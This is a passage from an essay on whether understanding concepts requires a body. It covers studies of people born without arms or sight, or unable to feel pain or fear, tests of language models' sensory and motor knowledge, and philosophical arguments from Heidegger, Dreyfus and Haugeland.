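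In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza accepted that action words activate the motor system but questioned whether this activity is part of understanding them. The word "lemon" can make someone's mouth water, but the saliva isn't part of knowing what a lemon is. Similarly, a reader might understand "kick" first and then activate the plan for kicking because the concept is linked to the motor system. Brain scans would look the same whether the motor activity was part of understanding the word or followed from it. Mahon and Caramazza proposed that the activity adds detail to an abstract concept on a particular occasion, so someone who lost it would understand kicking less well but still have the concept.

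Embodied theorists reply that the motor system responds too quickly for this. In 2006, for example, Véronique Boulenger and colleagues found that action verbs affected people's reaching movements within 200 milliseconds of appearing. But timing alone can't show whether motor activity helps people understand a word, because they may begin to grasp its meaning just as quickly, and activity could spread to the motor system before they have finished.

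A better reply is that interfering with the motor system should interfere with understanding, and some experiments seem to show this. Zubaida Shebani and Pulvermüller found in 2013 that people had more trouble recalling verbs for hand actions while moving their hands rhythmically, and verbs for foot actions while moving their feet. Vannuscorps and Caramazza respond that the task was to remember words briefly, and that people may use the motor system to rehearse a list without needing it to understand the words. They make the same objection to a study in which magnetic stimulation of the hand area sped up responses to action verbs, because the task required people to imagine performing the actions.

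Patients with Parkinson's disease or motor neurone disease often have difficulty naming or understanding pictures of actions. Their brain damage usually extends beyond the motor system, however, so it's hard to tell what causes the difficulty. Other patients lose much of the motor system but still understand actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, describe J.R., whom researchers followed for three years while a disease destroyed more and more of the brain areas that control action. J.R. found it increasingly difficult to perform actions, but went on recognising them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. This is a serious problem for the claim that people recognise actions by re-running their own motor plans. It doesn't show that J.R. could have learned about those actions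 without ever performing any.

### Actions without arms

People born without arms have never performed most hand actions, and evidence suggests that their motor cortex doesn't represent the missing limbs. If understanding an action requires covertly imitating it, they should have trouble understanding what other people do with their hands.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested whether people understand a movement by simulating it with their own bodies. They ran eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, the participants perceived, predicted and understood arm movements as efficiently as other people. Most people see a moving arm as slightly ahead of its real position, except when that would put the arm in an awkward position. Researchers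 had taken this illusion as a sign that viewers simulate the movement, but the participants experienced it too.

After studying how people watch actions, the same researchers tested in 2019 how people understand verbs. The two participants, a man and a woman with severely reduced upper limbs, had found their own ways of doing many things (the man writes with his feet) but had never done others, such as shovelling. The researchers timed them as they judged whether verbs referred to concrete or abstract actions, then compared the verbs for actions they had and hadn't performed. If motor experience were an important part of the concept, the two should have been unusually slow or inaccurate with the unfamiliar actions, but they weren't. The comparison participants had performed all the actions, yet five of the man's nine and five of the woman's eleven showed a bigger advantage for the same "performed"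 verbs than he or she did.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that motor representations aren't necessary for understanding action verbs efficiently. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two people. They estimated that 64% of the general population would show a bigger advantage than the man, but the true figure could plausibly be between 27% and 92%. The task was also undemanding, since someone can tell that "shovel" refers to a bodily action without knowing how lifting a loaded shovel feels in the back.

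Caramazza had argued against motor theories for years, but he and Vannuscorps later revised one of their conclusions in favour of those theories. For the 2023 study they added three new participants to five from their earlier work. In one test, participants watched longer and longer clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, until they could name the action. People born without arms needed no more of the clip than anyone else. In another test, the researchers showed an actor only as twelve moving dots at the head and main joints. The seven participants who had legs but absent or severely reduced arms typically recognised 10 of 20 arm actions, against 14 for the comparison group, but they did as well as that group on leg actions. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both. When the researchers showed the same arm actions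 as ordinary video, nearly everyone recognised nearly all of them.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description. When the match fails, they can covertly copy the movement, which keeps it in mind for longer and may help them identify it. These participants lacked that backup. Earlier research had also found that people born without arms are worse at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds. A body that can perform an action therefore seems to help with recognising it in difficult conditions, but isn't necessary in ordinary ones.

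An embodied theorist could object that someone without arms might simulate hand actions with other parts of the body. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* describes a 2025 study in which Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues scanned people, including some born without hands, as they used tools with their hands or feet. They found that parts of the motor system represent the type of action whichever limb performs it. The man who writes with his feet may therefore have a motor plan for writing that resembles other people's. Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that watching an action can activate a general plan of this kind, but they argue that this happens only after the viewer has recognised the action, so it can't explain the recognition. Their comparison of verbs largely avoids the objection, because the two participants had never shovelled with any part of the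 body.

### Colour without sight

Psychologists have found that people born blind know much more about colour than the philosopher John Locke expected. He thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" named a texture. But blind adults know that red is more like orange than like green, and, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they know how colours are arranged on the colour wheel. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age tend to think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

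In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) studied how people learn what animals look like. They gave 20 adults who were born blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. In the correlations below, which compare the results, 1 would mean that two sets of piles had the same pattern, and 0 that they were unrelated.

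| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed about shape much more than about colour. This is odd if blind people learn about appearance mainly from what sighted people tell them, because colour is the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with a word or two, such as "black and white" for pandas and zebras, and largely agreed on the labels. Their descriptions of the shape piles were long and vague and differed from person to person.

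Kim and colleagues propose that blind people work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. A robin is a bird, so it must have feathers and wings. This works well for shape and texture, but knowing that an animal is a bird doesn't help much in working out whether it is white or pink. The participants' answers support the idea. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said that hippos have bare skin. Most blind participants also said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, whereas most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't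 a bird.

Locke would have explained this differently. Blind people have felt round things and long things, so they know what a description of a shape means, but they have no experience of white to attach to the word. Kim and colleagues concede that their data can't fully rule this out, and an embodied theorist might claim the result as support, since colour is the only property in the table that people can't touch. Such a theorist could also cite *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered 2025 study in which blind and sighted participants shared most of their knowledge but differed in fine details that fitted their own sensory and motor experience. When they had to express words through silent gestures, blind participants produced relatively fewer gestures than sighted participants for animals and for objects too big to handle, but not for objects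 that people can pick up and use.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested Locke's explanation more directly in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. They asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of 54 kinds of object, including how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups judged that two bananas probably match, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar judgements about invented objects. As the psychology writer Barratt points out, blind participants could make these judgements from the type of object alone. For example, someone who knows why stop signs need to be easy to recognise can infer that a new kind of warning sign will have a standard colour. The groups agreed less about which colour a particular thing has, so the blind participants seem to have understood how colour works somewhat better than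 they knew specific colours.

But a blind person may know that bananas are yellow without colour playing much part in how they think about bananas. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could correctly name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

In 2020 Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues used brain scans to study how blind and sighted people represent the colours of fruits and vegetables. In both groups they found colour knowledge in a part of the left temporal lobe that also handles language. Only in sighted people did they also find it in visual areas that respond to seen colours. They concluded that the brain holds two forms of knowledge, one that comes from the senses and one that people can get from language alone. If so, sighted people have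 both forms of colour knowledge and blind people have only the second, which is close to Chalmers's view that a thinker without the experience can grasp "red" only in part. Anyone who denies that the sensory form belongs to the concept has to treat it as a separate ability, such as picking out a ripe tomato by eye.

### Pain and fear without the feeling

"Pain" looks like a harder case than "red", because a pain is a feeling, whereas a tomato is red whether or not anyone is looking. A few people are born unable to feel pain. They burn themselves on stoves and walk on broken bones, and they have to learn from other people what is dangerous. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked twelve of them to judge how much pain other people were in.

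When the researchers described an injury in words, these patients rated the pain much as other people did. They were also about as good at detecting pain in someone's face. But when they watched film clips of people getting hurt, without facial expressions or cries to guide them, their ratings were lower on average and more variable than other people's. Patients with more emotional empathy tended to give higher ratings. The patients therefore had trouble judging an unfamiliar injury just by looking at it. People who can feel pain may make such judgements by imagining the injury happening to them, while a patient who has never felt pain has to reason from what they have learned.

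Danziger's group later scanned such patients as they watched other people in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded in both the patients and the comparison group. These areas also respond when people are in pain themselves, but *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* gives two reasons to be cautious about concluding that the patients shared the feeling. The areas may respond to anything that seems important, not specifically to pain. The patients also used additional areas at the front of the brain, which may mean they were working out what the other person felt. The same paper reports an experiment that used hypnosis to reduce pain in people who can normally feel it, and their brains then responded less to other people's pain. Feeling pain therefore seems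 to affect how people who can feel it respond to others, even though someone who can't may reach many of the same judgements in another way.

Fear is a less clear-cut case, because the best-known patient did once feel it. S.M. is a woman with a rare genetic disease that destroyed the amygdala, a structure important for fear, on both sides of her brain. When researchers took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake and asked to touch more dangerous ones. Horror films and a haunted house didn't scare her either. Yet she could explain what fear is, describe situations that frighten people and use the word correctly.

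Her main difficulty was with faces. In the 1990s Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that S.M. often failed to recognise fear in photographs of faces. When they asked her to draw facial expressions, she managed the other emotions but said she didn't know what a frightened face looked like. Adolphs and colleagues later found that she didn't look at people's eyes, which are the most informative part of a frightened face, and that she recognised fear normally when told to look there. Her difficulty came at least partly from where she directed her attention, so it isn't clear evidence that someone who can't feel fear has a defective concept of it.

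S.M. also remembered being afraid as a child, when a large dog cornered her, so she could have formed the concept before the disease destroyed her amygdala. She had not lost fear completely, either. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that she panicked when she breathed air high in carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. Her case is good evidence that a person can keep using "fear" competently while feeling very little of it in daily life, but it is almost no evidence about whether someone who had never been afraid could learn what the word means.

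### What none of the participants lacked

Each of these studies examines people who lack one source of experience but have others. The blind participants could touch a cup or a cat, the man without arms had spent a lifetime using his feet, and people who can't feel pain still get hungry and know what it is like to be miserable. Those other sources may make up for the missing one, so the studies can't show what would remain of human concepts if every source were missing.

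The brain can also adapt to a missing sense or limb, so someone could reach normal performance by unusual means. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reviews studies that test embodied theories by disrupting or removing sensory and motor experience. It notes that in people born blind, the brain areas that normally handle vision respond to language, which may give them extra resources for understanding speech. Vannuscorps and Caramazza acknowledge that a similar adaptation could explain the performance of people without arms, but they consider it the less likely explanation because those participants tend to make the same errors and use the same brain areas as everyone else.

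The strongest form of the embodied theory can't appeal to such adaptations. It holds that seeing or gripping is part of understanding certain concepts, so no adaptation could produce that understanding without it. The evidence from blindness and missing limbs makes this claim hard to maintain for concepts such as "guitar playing". The claim is more plausible for "red" and "pain", where people without the experience lack something that descriptions don't seem to replace. But none of these studies counts against a weaker theory, which says only that human concepts need some kind of bodily experience.

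The participants also had language, which they learned from people who could see, use their hands and feel pain. The blind participants must have learned much of what they knew about colour this way. They combined it with everything else they knew about fruit, signs and animals, much of which they had learned by touching and using things. No study of people can remove this other knowledge and leave only language, which is all that a model trained only on text starts with.

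## What language models learn about perception and action

If text contains much of what people know about "red" and "cup", a model trained only on text should learn it, and researchers should be able to identify what the model still lacks. They have studied models' word ratings and internal states, and tested whether models that process video can tell what a moving person is doing.

### Comparing similarities

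Testing whether a chatbot's concepts are related to one another as people's are is more informative than asking it whether blood is red, because that answer appears many times in its training text. Abdou and colleagues took this approach in 2021, when they studied how text-only models arrange colours.

The method works for any set of words. Researchers represent each word as a list of numbers, which can be ratings (such as how much people experience what it names through smell) or the vector that the network assigns to it. They then calculate the distance between every two words, once for people and once for the model, which gives two tables called *similarity matrices*. Finally, they check whether word pairs that are close in one table are also close in the other.

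Suppose people rate three words from 0 to 5 for how much they involve the hands and the mouth. They give "cup" 4 for hands and 4 for mouth, "hammer" 5 and 0, and "song" 1 and 5. A model's ratings are 4 and 1 for "cup", 4 and 0 for "hammer", and 1 and 4 for "song". If we plot each word as a point using people's ratings, the distance between "cup" and "hammer" is √((4 − 5)² + (4 − 0)²), or about 4.1.

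| Pair | Distance (people) | Rank | Distance (model) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, hammer | 4.1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| cup, song | 3.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 2 |
| hammer, song | 6.4 | 3 | 5.0 | 3 |

A common way to compare the rankings is the Spearman correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs. Here the ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, whereas identical rankings would give 1. The model's ratings for "cup" reflect holding but largely leave out drinking, so they put "cup" much too close to "hammer". Rating every word one point too low would not reduce the correlation, because the distances between words would stay the same.

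### Smell, touch and movement in 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 English words, using human ratings from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, size and how easy they are to picture. Xu and colleagues used seven of these qualities, which they called non-sensorimotor. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

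The researchers gave four models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google, almost the same instructions as the human raters. Newer models have since replaced all four. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how much it experienced a word by sensing or moving, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked how much *human beings* experience it instead. The ratings therefore measure what a model can report about human experience. A sceptic can accept that a model can report this without accepting that it understands "cup".

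The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at above 0.5 on most of the non-sensorimotor qualities, and GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness. Agreement was weaker for the senses and for actions. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence of such a gap.

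| Domain | Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 did much better than the paper's title suggests. For vision, touch and actions with the hands, its ratings matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched one another. This isn't evidence of greater knowledge, because individual ratings are noisy. A model trained on text from millions of writers may come close to the average opinion, which usually predicts one person's ratings better than another person's ratings do.

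The models did worse on similarity matrices, because these test how all the senses or all the body parts combine. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor one (0.13 standard deviations), but far lower in the motor domain (1.87). For the Google models, it was far lower in both, and no worse in the motor domain than in the sensory one. In this analysis, only the OpenAI models show the decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features that the paper's summary describes as steady, and most of their decline is between the sensory and motor domains.

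Xu and colleagues also tested what training on images adds. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. The researchers first measured how closely people's ratings on each dimension follow their ratings for vision. The link is strong for how easily people can picture something (0.69) and almost absent for taste (0.01). The closer a dimension's link with vision, the more GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. This link accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI hasn't published, so the comparison can't prove that images caused the gains. But a general improvement wouldn't obviously favour the dimensions linked with vision. Touch was among the dimensions that gained, so a model may learn something about how a cup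 feels from pictures of cups.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how their bodies move, because readers don't need to be told which muscles to use to pick up a cup. Or concepts of action may depend more on bodily experience than concepts such as colour do.

### Knowing it when asked

Xu and colleagues also tested a later model, DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared models with people on thirteen kinds of word rating and also found weaker agreement on those involving the senses. More recent models rate words well but differ from people in what they produce unprompted.

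*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In a test that involved rating 751 nouns on fourteen dimensions, the best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models did better. But only one of the fourteen dimensions concerned movement, so the average correlation doesn't show whether models are still weak on actions.

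They also gave the models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into types, such as sensory and motor properties, feelings, social matters and word associations, and compared how often each type came up for each word in the models' answers and in people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, although two groups of people would reach about 0.97, and larger models did no better. The models produced more word associations than people did, and fewer feelings and internal states. Their overall share of sensory and motor properties was close to people's, but they often attached those properties to different words. A second experiment, with other words and categories, gave almost the same result.

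The human figure of 0.97 compares the average answers of two groups of people. Ten runs of one model are more like ten answers from one person, who would match a group less well than another group would. This exaggerates the gap between models and people but probably doesn't account for all of it, because the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't draw on it as people do. They also found features inside Google's Gemma models that track dimensions such as "sensorimotor" and "social". Strengthening one of these features made the model list more properties of that kind.

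Further training can bring out such knowledge. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of the senses and actions involved in 2,358 English concepts. For 1,572 test words, the correlation between the model's similarity matrix and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised agreement about actions from 0.11 to 0.35.

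After training on ratings, the model was much better at rating words outside the training set, even though it had been given no body or new pictures. It must already have had a good deal of information about what people see, smell and do with things, and the training taught it to express that information as a rating. So a low score on a rating task doesn't show how much a model has failed to learn.

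But the model's ratings hardly improved when Wu and colleagues trained it in a question-and-answer format instead. If training had given the model a better understanding of how a cup feels, the format shouldn't have mattered so much. Part of the earlier improvement probably came from the model getting better at the rating task itself.

### What can happen to a drink

Much of what people know about cups and drinks is what they can do with them. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling it "using yesterday" is inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for these four categories inside small open models that work only with text.

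The researchers gave a model pairs of sentences that differed in category but were otherwise alike, such as one about baking a cake in the usual way and one about baking it inside a freezer. They recorded the model's internal state at the full stop of each sentence and subtracted one from the other. They then averaged these differences over many pairs to get a *difference vector*, a direction in the model's internal space that ran from impossible to probable. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along this direction, a test on which guessing would get half the pairs right.

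The obvious alternative to the difference vectors is string probability, the probability a model assigns to a sentence as a string of words. String probability was systematically wrong about sentences like "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", because words that often occur together can make a nonsensical sentence more probable. In models with at least two billion parameters, the difference vectors classified every type of pair at least as well as string probability did, and sometimes much better. They also worked on sentences from other studies, including ones that were impossible for different reasons, such as one in which a person is about to be born with wings. Results for smaller models were mixed.

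People don't always agree about what is possible, and the vectors captured some of this disagreement. Lepori and colleagues used a sentence's position along three of the vectors to predict what proportion of people would put it in each category. The examples below come from Gemma-2-9B, and each number is the actual or predicted proportion of people who consider the event possible.

| Someone is about to... | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from string probability |
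|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The vectors predicted human judgements better than string probability did in all three collections tested. The model never gets tired, but it has learned from text roughly how long people think someone can stay awake, though it rates five years as more plausible than people do.

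*Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that people rate impossible events, such as chilling a drink with fire, and inconceivable ones, such as chilling it with yesterday, as about equally unlikely, but can still tell them apart. They might do so by trying to picture the event, since one can at least picture someone holding a drink over a fire. In the models, the vector that separates the two categories was related to how easily people could picture a sentence. A model that has never received an image can therefore draw a distinction that people may draw by imagining. This is good evidence that text contains a lot of knowledge about physical things, but it doesn't show that models and people draw the distinction in the same way.

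### Recognising a body from a few dots

Vannuscorps and Caramazza used *point-light displays*, clips that show an actor only as moving dots. These displays leave out clothes, objects and surroundings, so viewers have to recognise the action from the movement. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) showed 228 such clips to six multimodal models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

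When the models chose the right action from three options for clips of one person, they scored between 29% and 41%. Guessing would score 33%, and the two people who took the test scored 93%. The highest average for any model was 50%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on clips of two people interacting, across multiple-choice questions and free descriptions. The paper describes all the models as performing above chance, but several of the individual scores it reports are below chance.

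The test was hard for the models for reasons unrelated to having a body. They received eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, each only 128 pixels wide, which may show very little of a dance. Models can also improve quickly at this kind of task. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* that Gemini 2.0 failed to recognize a human figure in a simple dot display. Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better, though rotating the figure slightly could still cause errors. These are 2025 models, and their scores may not apply to their successors.

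According to both papers, people are good at this partly because they know from the inside how a body moves. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested people born without arms, who typically did only somewhat worse than other people at recognising arm actions from dots. So a lack of arms can't be the whole reason a model does little better than guessing, although these participants had other limbs and a lifetime of moving them.

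A more recent benchmark, *SOMA* (October 2026), uses ordinary video to test models on the body movements of people wearing a camera. The best models scored 74.6% on identifying which hand someone was using and 71.4% on telling opposite movements apart, both of which they could often judge from a few frames. Most models scored below 40% when they had to follow a movement through the clip, such as when putting its stages in order. Larger models did better but remained well short of people. Three models adapted to this kind of video did no better than general models of similar size. *SOMA* links this to their training data, which describes actions, objects and intentions but not posture or whole-body movement.

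Models also have trouble with movement when no person is in view. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), eight models had to pick the camera's movement from six options. People scored 98% and the models scored between 14% and 24%, when guessing would score about 17%. This suggests that the models, most of them from 2025, were bad at following any change from frame to frame. A program without a body could solve much of this task by measuring how pixels shift between frames, even if people recognise a turning camera because they have turned their own heads, as an embodied theorist could argue.

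Other tests ask a model to act in a simulated environment or to answer questions about one. Kadambi and colleagues cite three, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored highest of the models tested in each. It completed 25% of the tasks in EmbodiedEval, where people completed 97%. It averaged 29% in EmbodiedBench, and 50% in ECBench, where people averaged 95%. These scores are too old to show what models can do in late 2026. In EmbodiedBench, models did well at high-level tasks and badly at low-level ones. That pattern may outlast the scores, because texts often give the steps for making tea but rarely describe the force needed to lift a full cup without spilling it.

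### Robots that learned words first

Robot models can learn from that missing information. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) discusses two, OpenVLA and pi-0, which are called vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model already trained on text and images from the internet. They then train it on records of real robots, which pair camera images and instructions with the commands that moved the arm. The finished model takes an instruction and a camera image and produces movements. If the instruction is to pick up a cup gently, the word "gently" has to change how the arm moves.

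Bakshi, a lawyer who writes about the requirements for general intelligence, accepts that this is a real advance but objects to the order of learning. A child handles cups for months before learning the word, and on the embodied view this handling forms the concept. The robot model gets its concept of a cup from text and images, then learns to control an arm. Bakshi calls this a developmental inversion and argues that adding a body to a system that already has concepts doesn't repeat the process by which bodies form them.

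This correctly describes how these models differ from children. Whether the difference matters depends on whether later training can change earlier concepts or only attach movements to them. People often learn the words first. Someone may read about sailing for years before stepping into a boat, and nobody would say this makes their concept of sailing permanently inferior. Bakshi could answer that the reader already knew about wind, water and balance from experience, while the robot model had no such experience to build on.

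Wu and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think that later training can substantially change what a model has already learned. After training on human ratings, the model matched people best on different words than before, which suggests that the training had reorganised its ratings rather than improving them all a little. But the model was trained on ratings, not movement. A more direct test would compare a robot model's concept of "cup" before and after it learned to use its arm. If its similarity matrix for objects moved closer to the human one, including for objects it had never handled, the objection about order would be much weaker. If the model's movements improved but the matrix stayed the same, Bakshi would have good evidence that the body had come too late.

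### Missing data or missing experience

The remaining gaps may exist because models lack information that people happen to get through their bodies, in which case better recordings would supply it. Or models may lack something that only having and using a body can give.

Most of the evidence so far fits the first reading. GPT-4 improved most on the dimensions where images would be expected to help. Models are weakest on movement, which people seldom describe in detail and which video models receive only as a handful of frames. Wu and colleagues closed much of the gap by training a model to express what it had already learned, so some of the gap isn't due to missing information.

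Unprompted word associations are harder to explain this way. Models can rate how much a word has to do with emotion, yet they mention feelings less often than people do, and making the models larger hasn't helped. One possible explanation is that feelings come to people's minds because people have them. Another is that developers train models to give the tidy, impersonal answers that users tend to want from an assistant. Comparing the same model before and after that training would help show which explanation is right.

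To tell the two readings apart, researchers would have to vary whether a system acts while keeping the information it receives the same. They could train one system on recordings of a robot handling thousands of objects, including video, the forces on its fingers and the position of every joint. A second system of the same design would control the robot itself, receiving the same kind and amount of information as a result of its own choices. Researchers would then test both on tasks that neither had trained for, such as recognising point-light figures from unusual angles or predicting whether a stuck lid will come loose. If the first system did as well as the second and both approached human performance, that would show that what had been missing was data. If the first levelled off well below the second however many recordings it received, that would show that a system learns something by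 acting that it doesn't learn from recordings. OpenVLA and pi-0 can't show which reading is right, because they learned from recordings.

Researchers also need to know how much information about perception and action text contains, which is difficult to measure with commercial models whose training data may include images or the human ratings themselves. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) describes a cleaner method. It uses simple word vectors, calculated only from which words occur near each other, to train a basic statistical model to predict human ratings of the senses and actions involved in each word. It then tests the model on words left out of the training. Any success on those words must come from information in the language.

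Even a clear result from the robot experiment would satisfy only people who think bodily experience matters because of what it teaches, not those who think feeling a cup's warmth and weight is part of understanding "cup".

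## Whether meaning depends on having needs

A robot that had learned to pour tea without spilling a drop would still never want any. Some philosophers think this is more serious than any gap in what the robot knows. Set out in steps, their reasoning is:

1. Things matter only to a being that can fare well or badly.
2. To have meaning for a being, a thing must matter to it in some way.
3. Nobody understands a concept that has no meaning for them.
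4. So a system with nothing at stake understands nothing.

Much depends on step 2, because "meaning" has two senses. An old letter can mean a great deal to a widow, in the sense that it matters to her. The word "letter" means something in the sense that it is about letters. People know what many words are about without caring about the things themselves. Someone with no garden and no wish for one still understands "lawnmower". To connect the two senses, a defender of step 2 has to show that words can be about things only for a being to whom *something* matters, even if lawnmowers don't. Philosophers and scientists have given very different reasons for thinking so. They also disagree about what has to matter, whether a person's projects, their sense of who they are, their survival or their feelings.

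### Concern and relevance

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger described a carpenter using a hammer. She uses it without first seeing a lump of metal on a stick and working out what it is for. She only looks at it as an object with properties when it breaks or turns out to be too heavy. The hammer is for driving nails, the nails hold boards together, the boards keep out the rain, and the chain ends with people who need somewhere to live. Heidegger thought that people are always concerned with their own lives, and that tools are tools only because of that concern.

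Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that a description of a hammer's parts tells us little about what a hammer is. Swapping the wooden handle for a plastic one still leaves a hammer, and they argue that we recognise it as one because we have hammered, passed hammers to other people and watched them drive nails. This is a good reason to connect the concept with skilled use, but a robot could have that skill without needing a house, so the example doesn't yet show that the concept depends on a need.

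In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the third edition of a book first published in 1972, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned Heidegger's idea into a criticism of AI. He asked how people know what is relevant. Someone betting on a horse will look at its age, past races and jockey. But the horse might be allergic to a weed near the track, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and no programmer could list every fact that might matter. Dreyfus thought people cope because their needs and purposes already make some things stand out. He also denied that needs are like the fixed objectives a programmer gives a computer. A man who falls in love didn't need that particular woman before he met her, and he learns what he needed by finding it.

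Dreyfus was writing about programs that worked from facts and rules their programmers had written down. Language models learn from text which considerations people treat as relevant, so a chatbot can bring up a horse's allergies even though nobody listed them. His argument now looks wrong as a prediction of what computers would be able to do. His defenders can answer that the models got their sense of relevance from writers who had needs. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why a sense of relevance acquired this way isn't good enough for understanding.

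### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland put the complaint more bluntly in a 1979 essay on natural language, writing that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". But he didn't think this explained every difficulty in understanding language. In one of his examples, some boys put away their guns and run out to the car. The guns are toys if their father has just come home and interrupted a game of cowboys, but real if the police have just interrupted a robbery. To know which, a reader needs to keep track of the situation but doesn't need to care about the boys.

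Haugeland told a story about a friend whose white rat took fright at a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. She couldn't move without crushing it, so she had to take her jeans down in public, and passers-by applauded. Haugeland thought people find this funny because they put themselves in her place. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, his point was that computers have no sense of self for experience to enlarge or diminish. Guilt, shame and embarrassment all involve such a sense, and he held that we can understand some of what people say only if we share it. Even someone translating an embarrassing story into German would have to understand what was embarrassing about it.

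This claim covers only some of what people say, and it gives no reason to think that a computer couldn't understand "cup". It is also open to doubt in the cases it does cover. Someone who never gets embarrassed might learn exactly what embarrasses other people, much as people who have never felt pain can judge a described injury about as well as anyone else. Haugeland could reply that explaining a joke is different from getting it. But people often explain jokes that they don't find funny, and we don't usually say that they have failed to understand them.

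In later work Haugeland gave caring a wider role. He thought that understanding something requires taking responsibility for getting it right, which means minding when one's beliefs conflict and doing something about it. On this reading, understanding anything, including arithmetic, requires caring, so engineers could not first build a machine that understood everything except embarrassment and then add caring to it.

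### Living things

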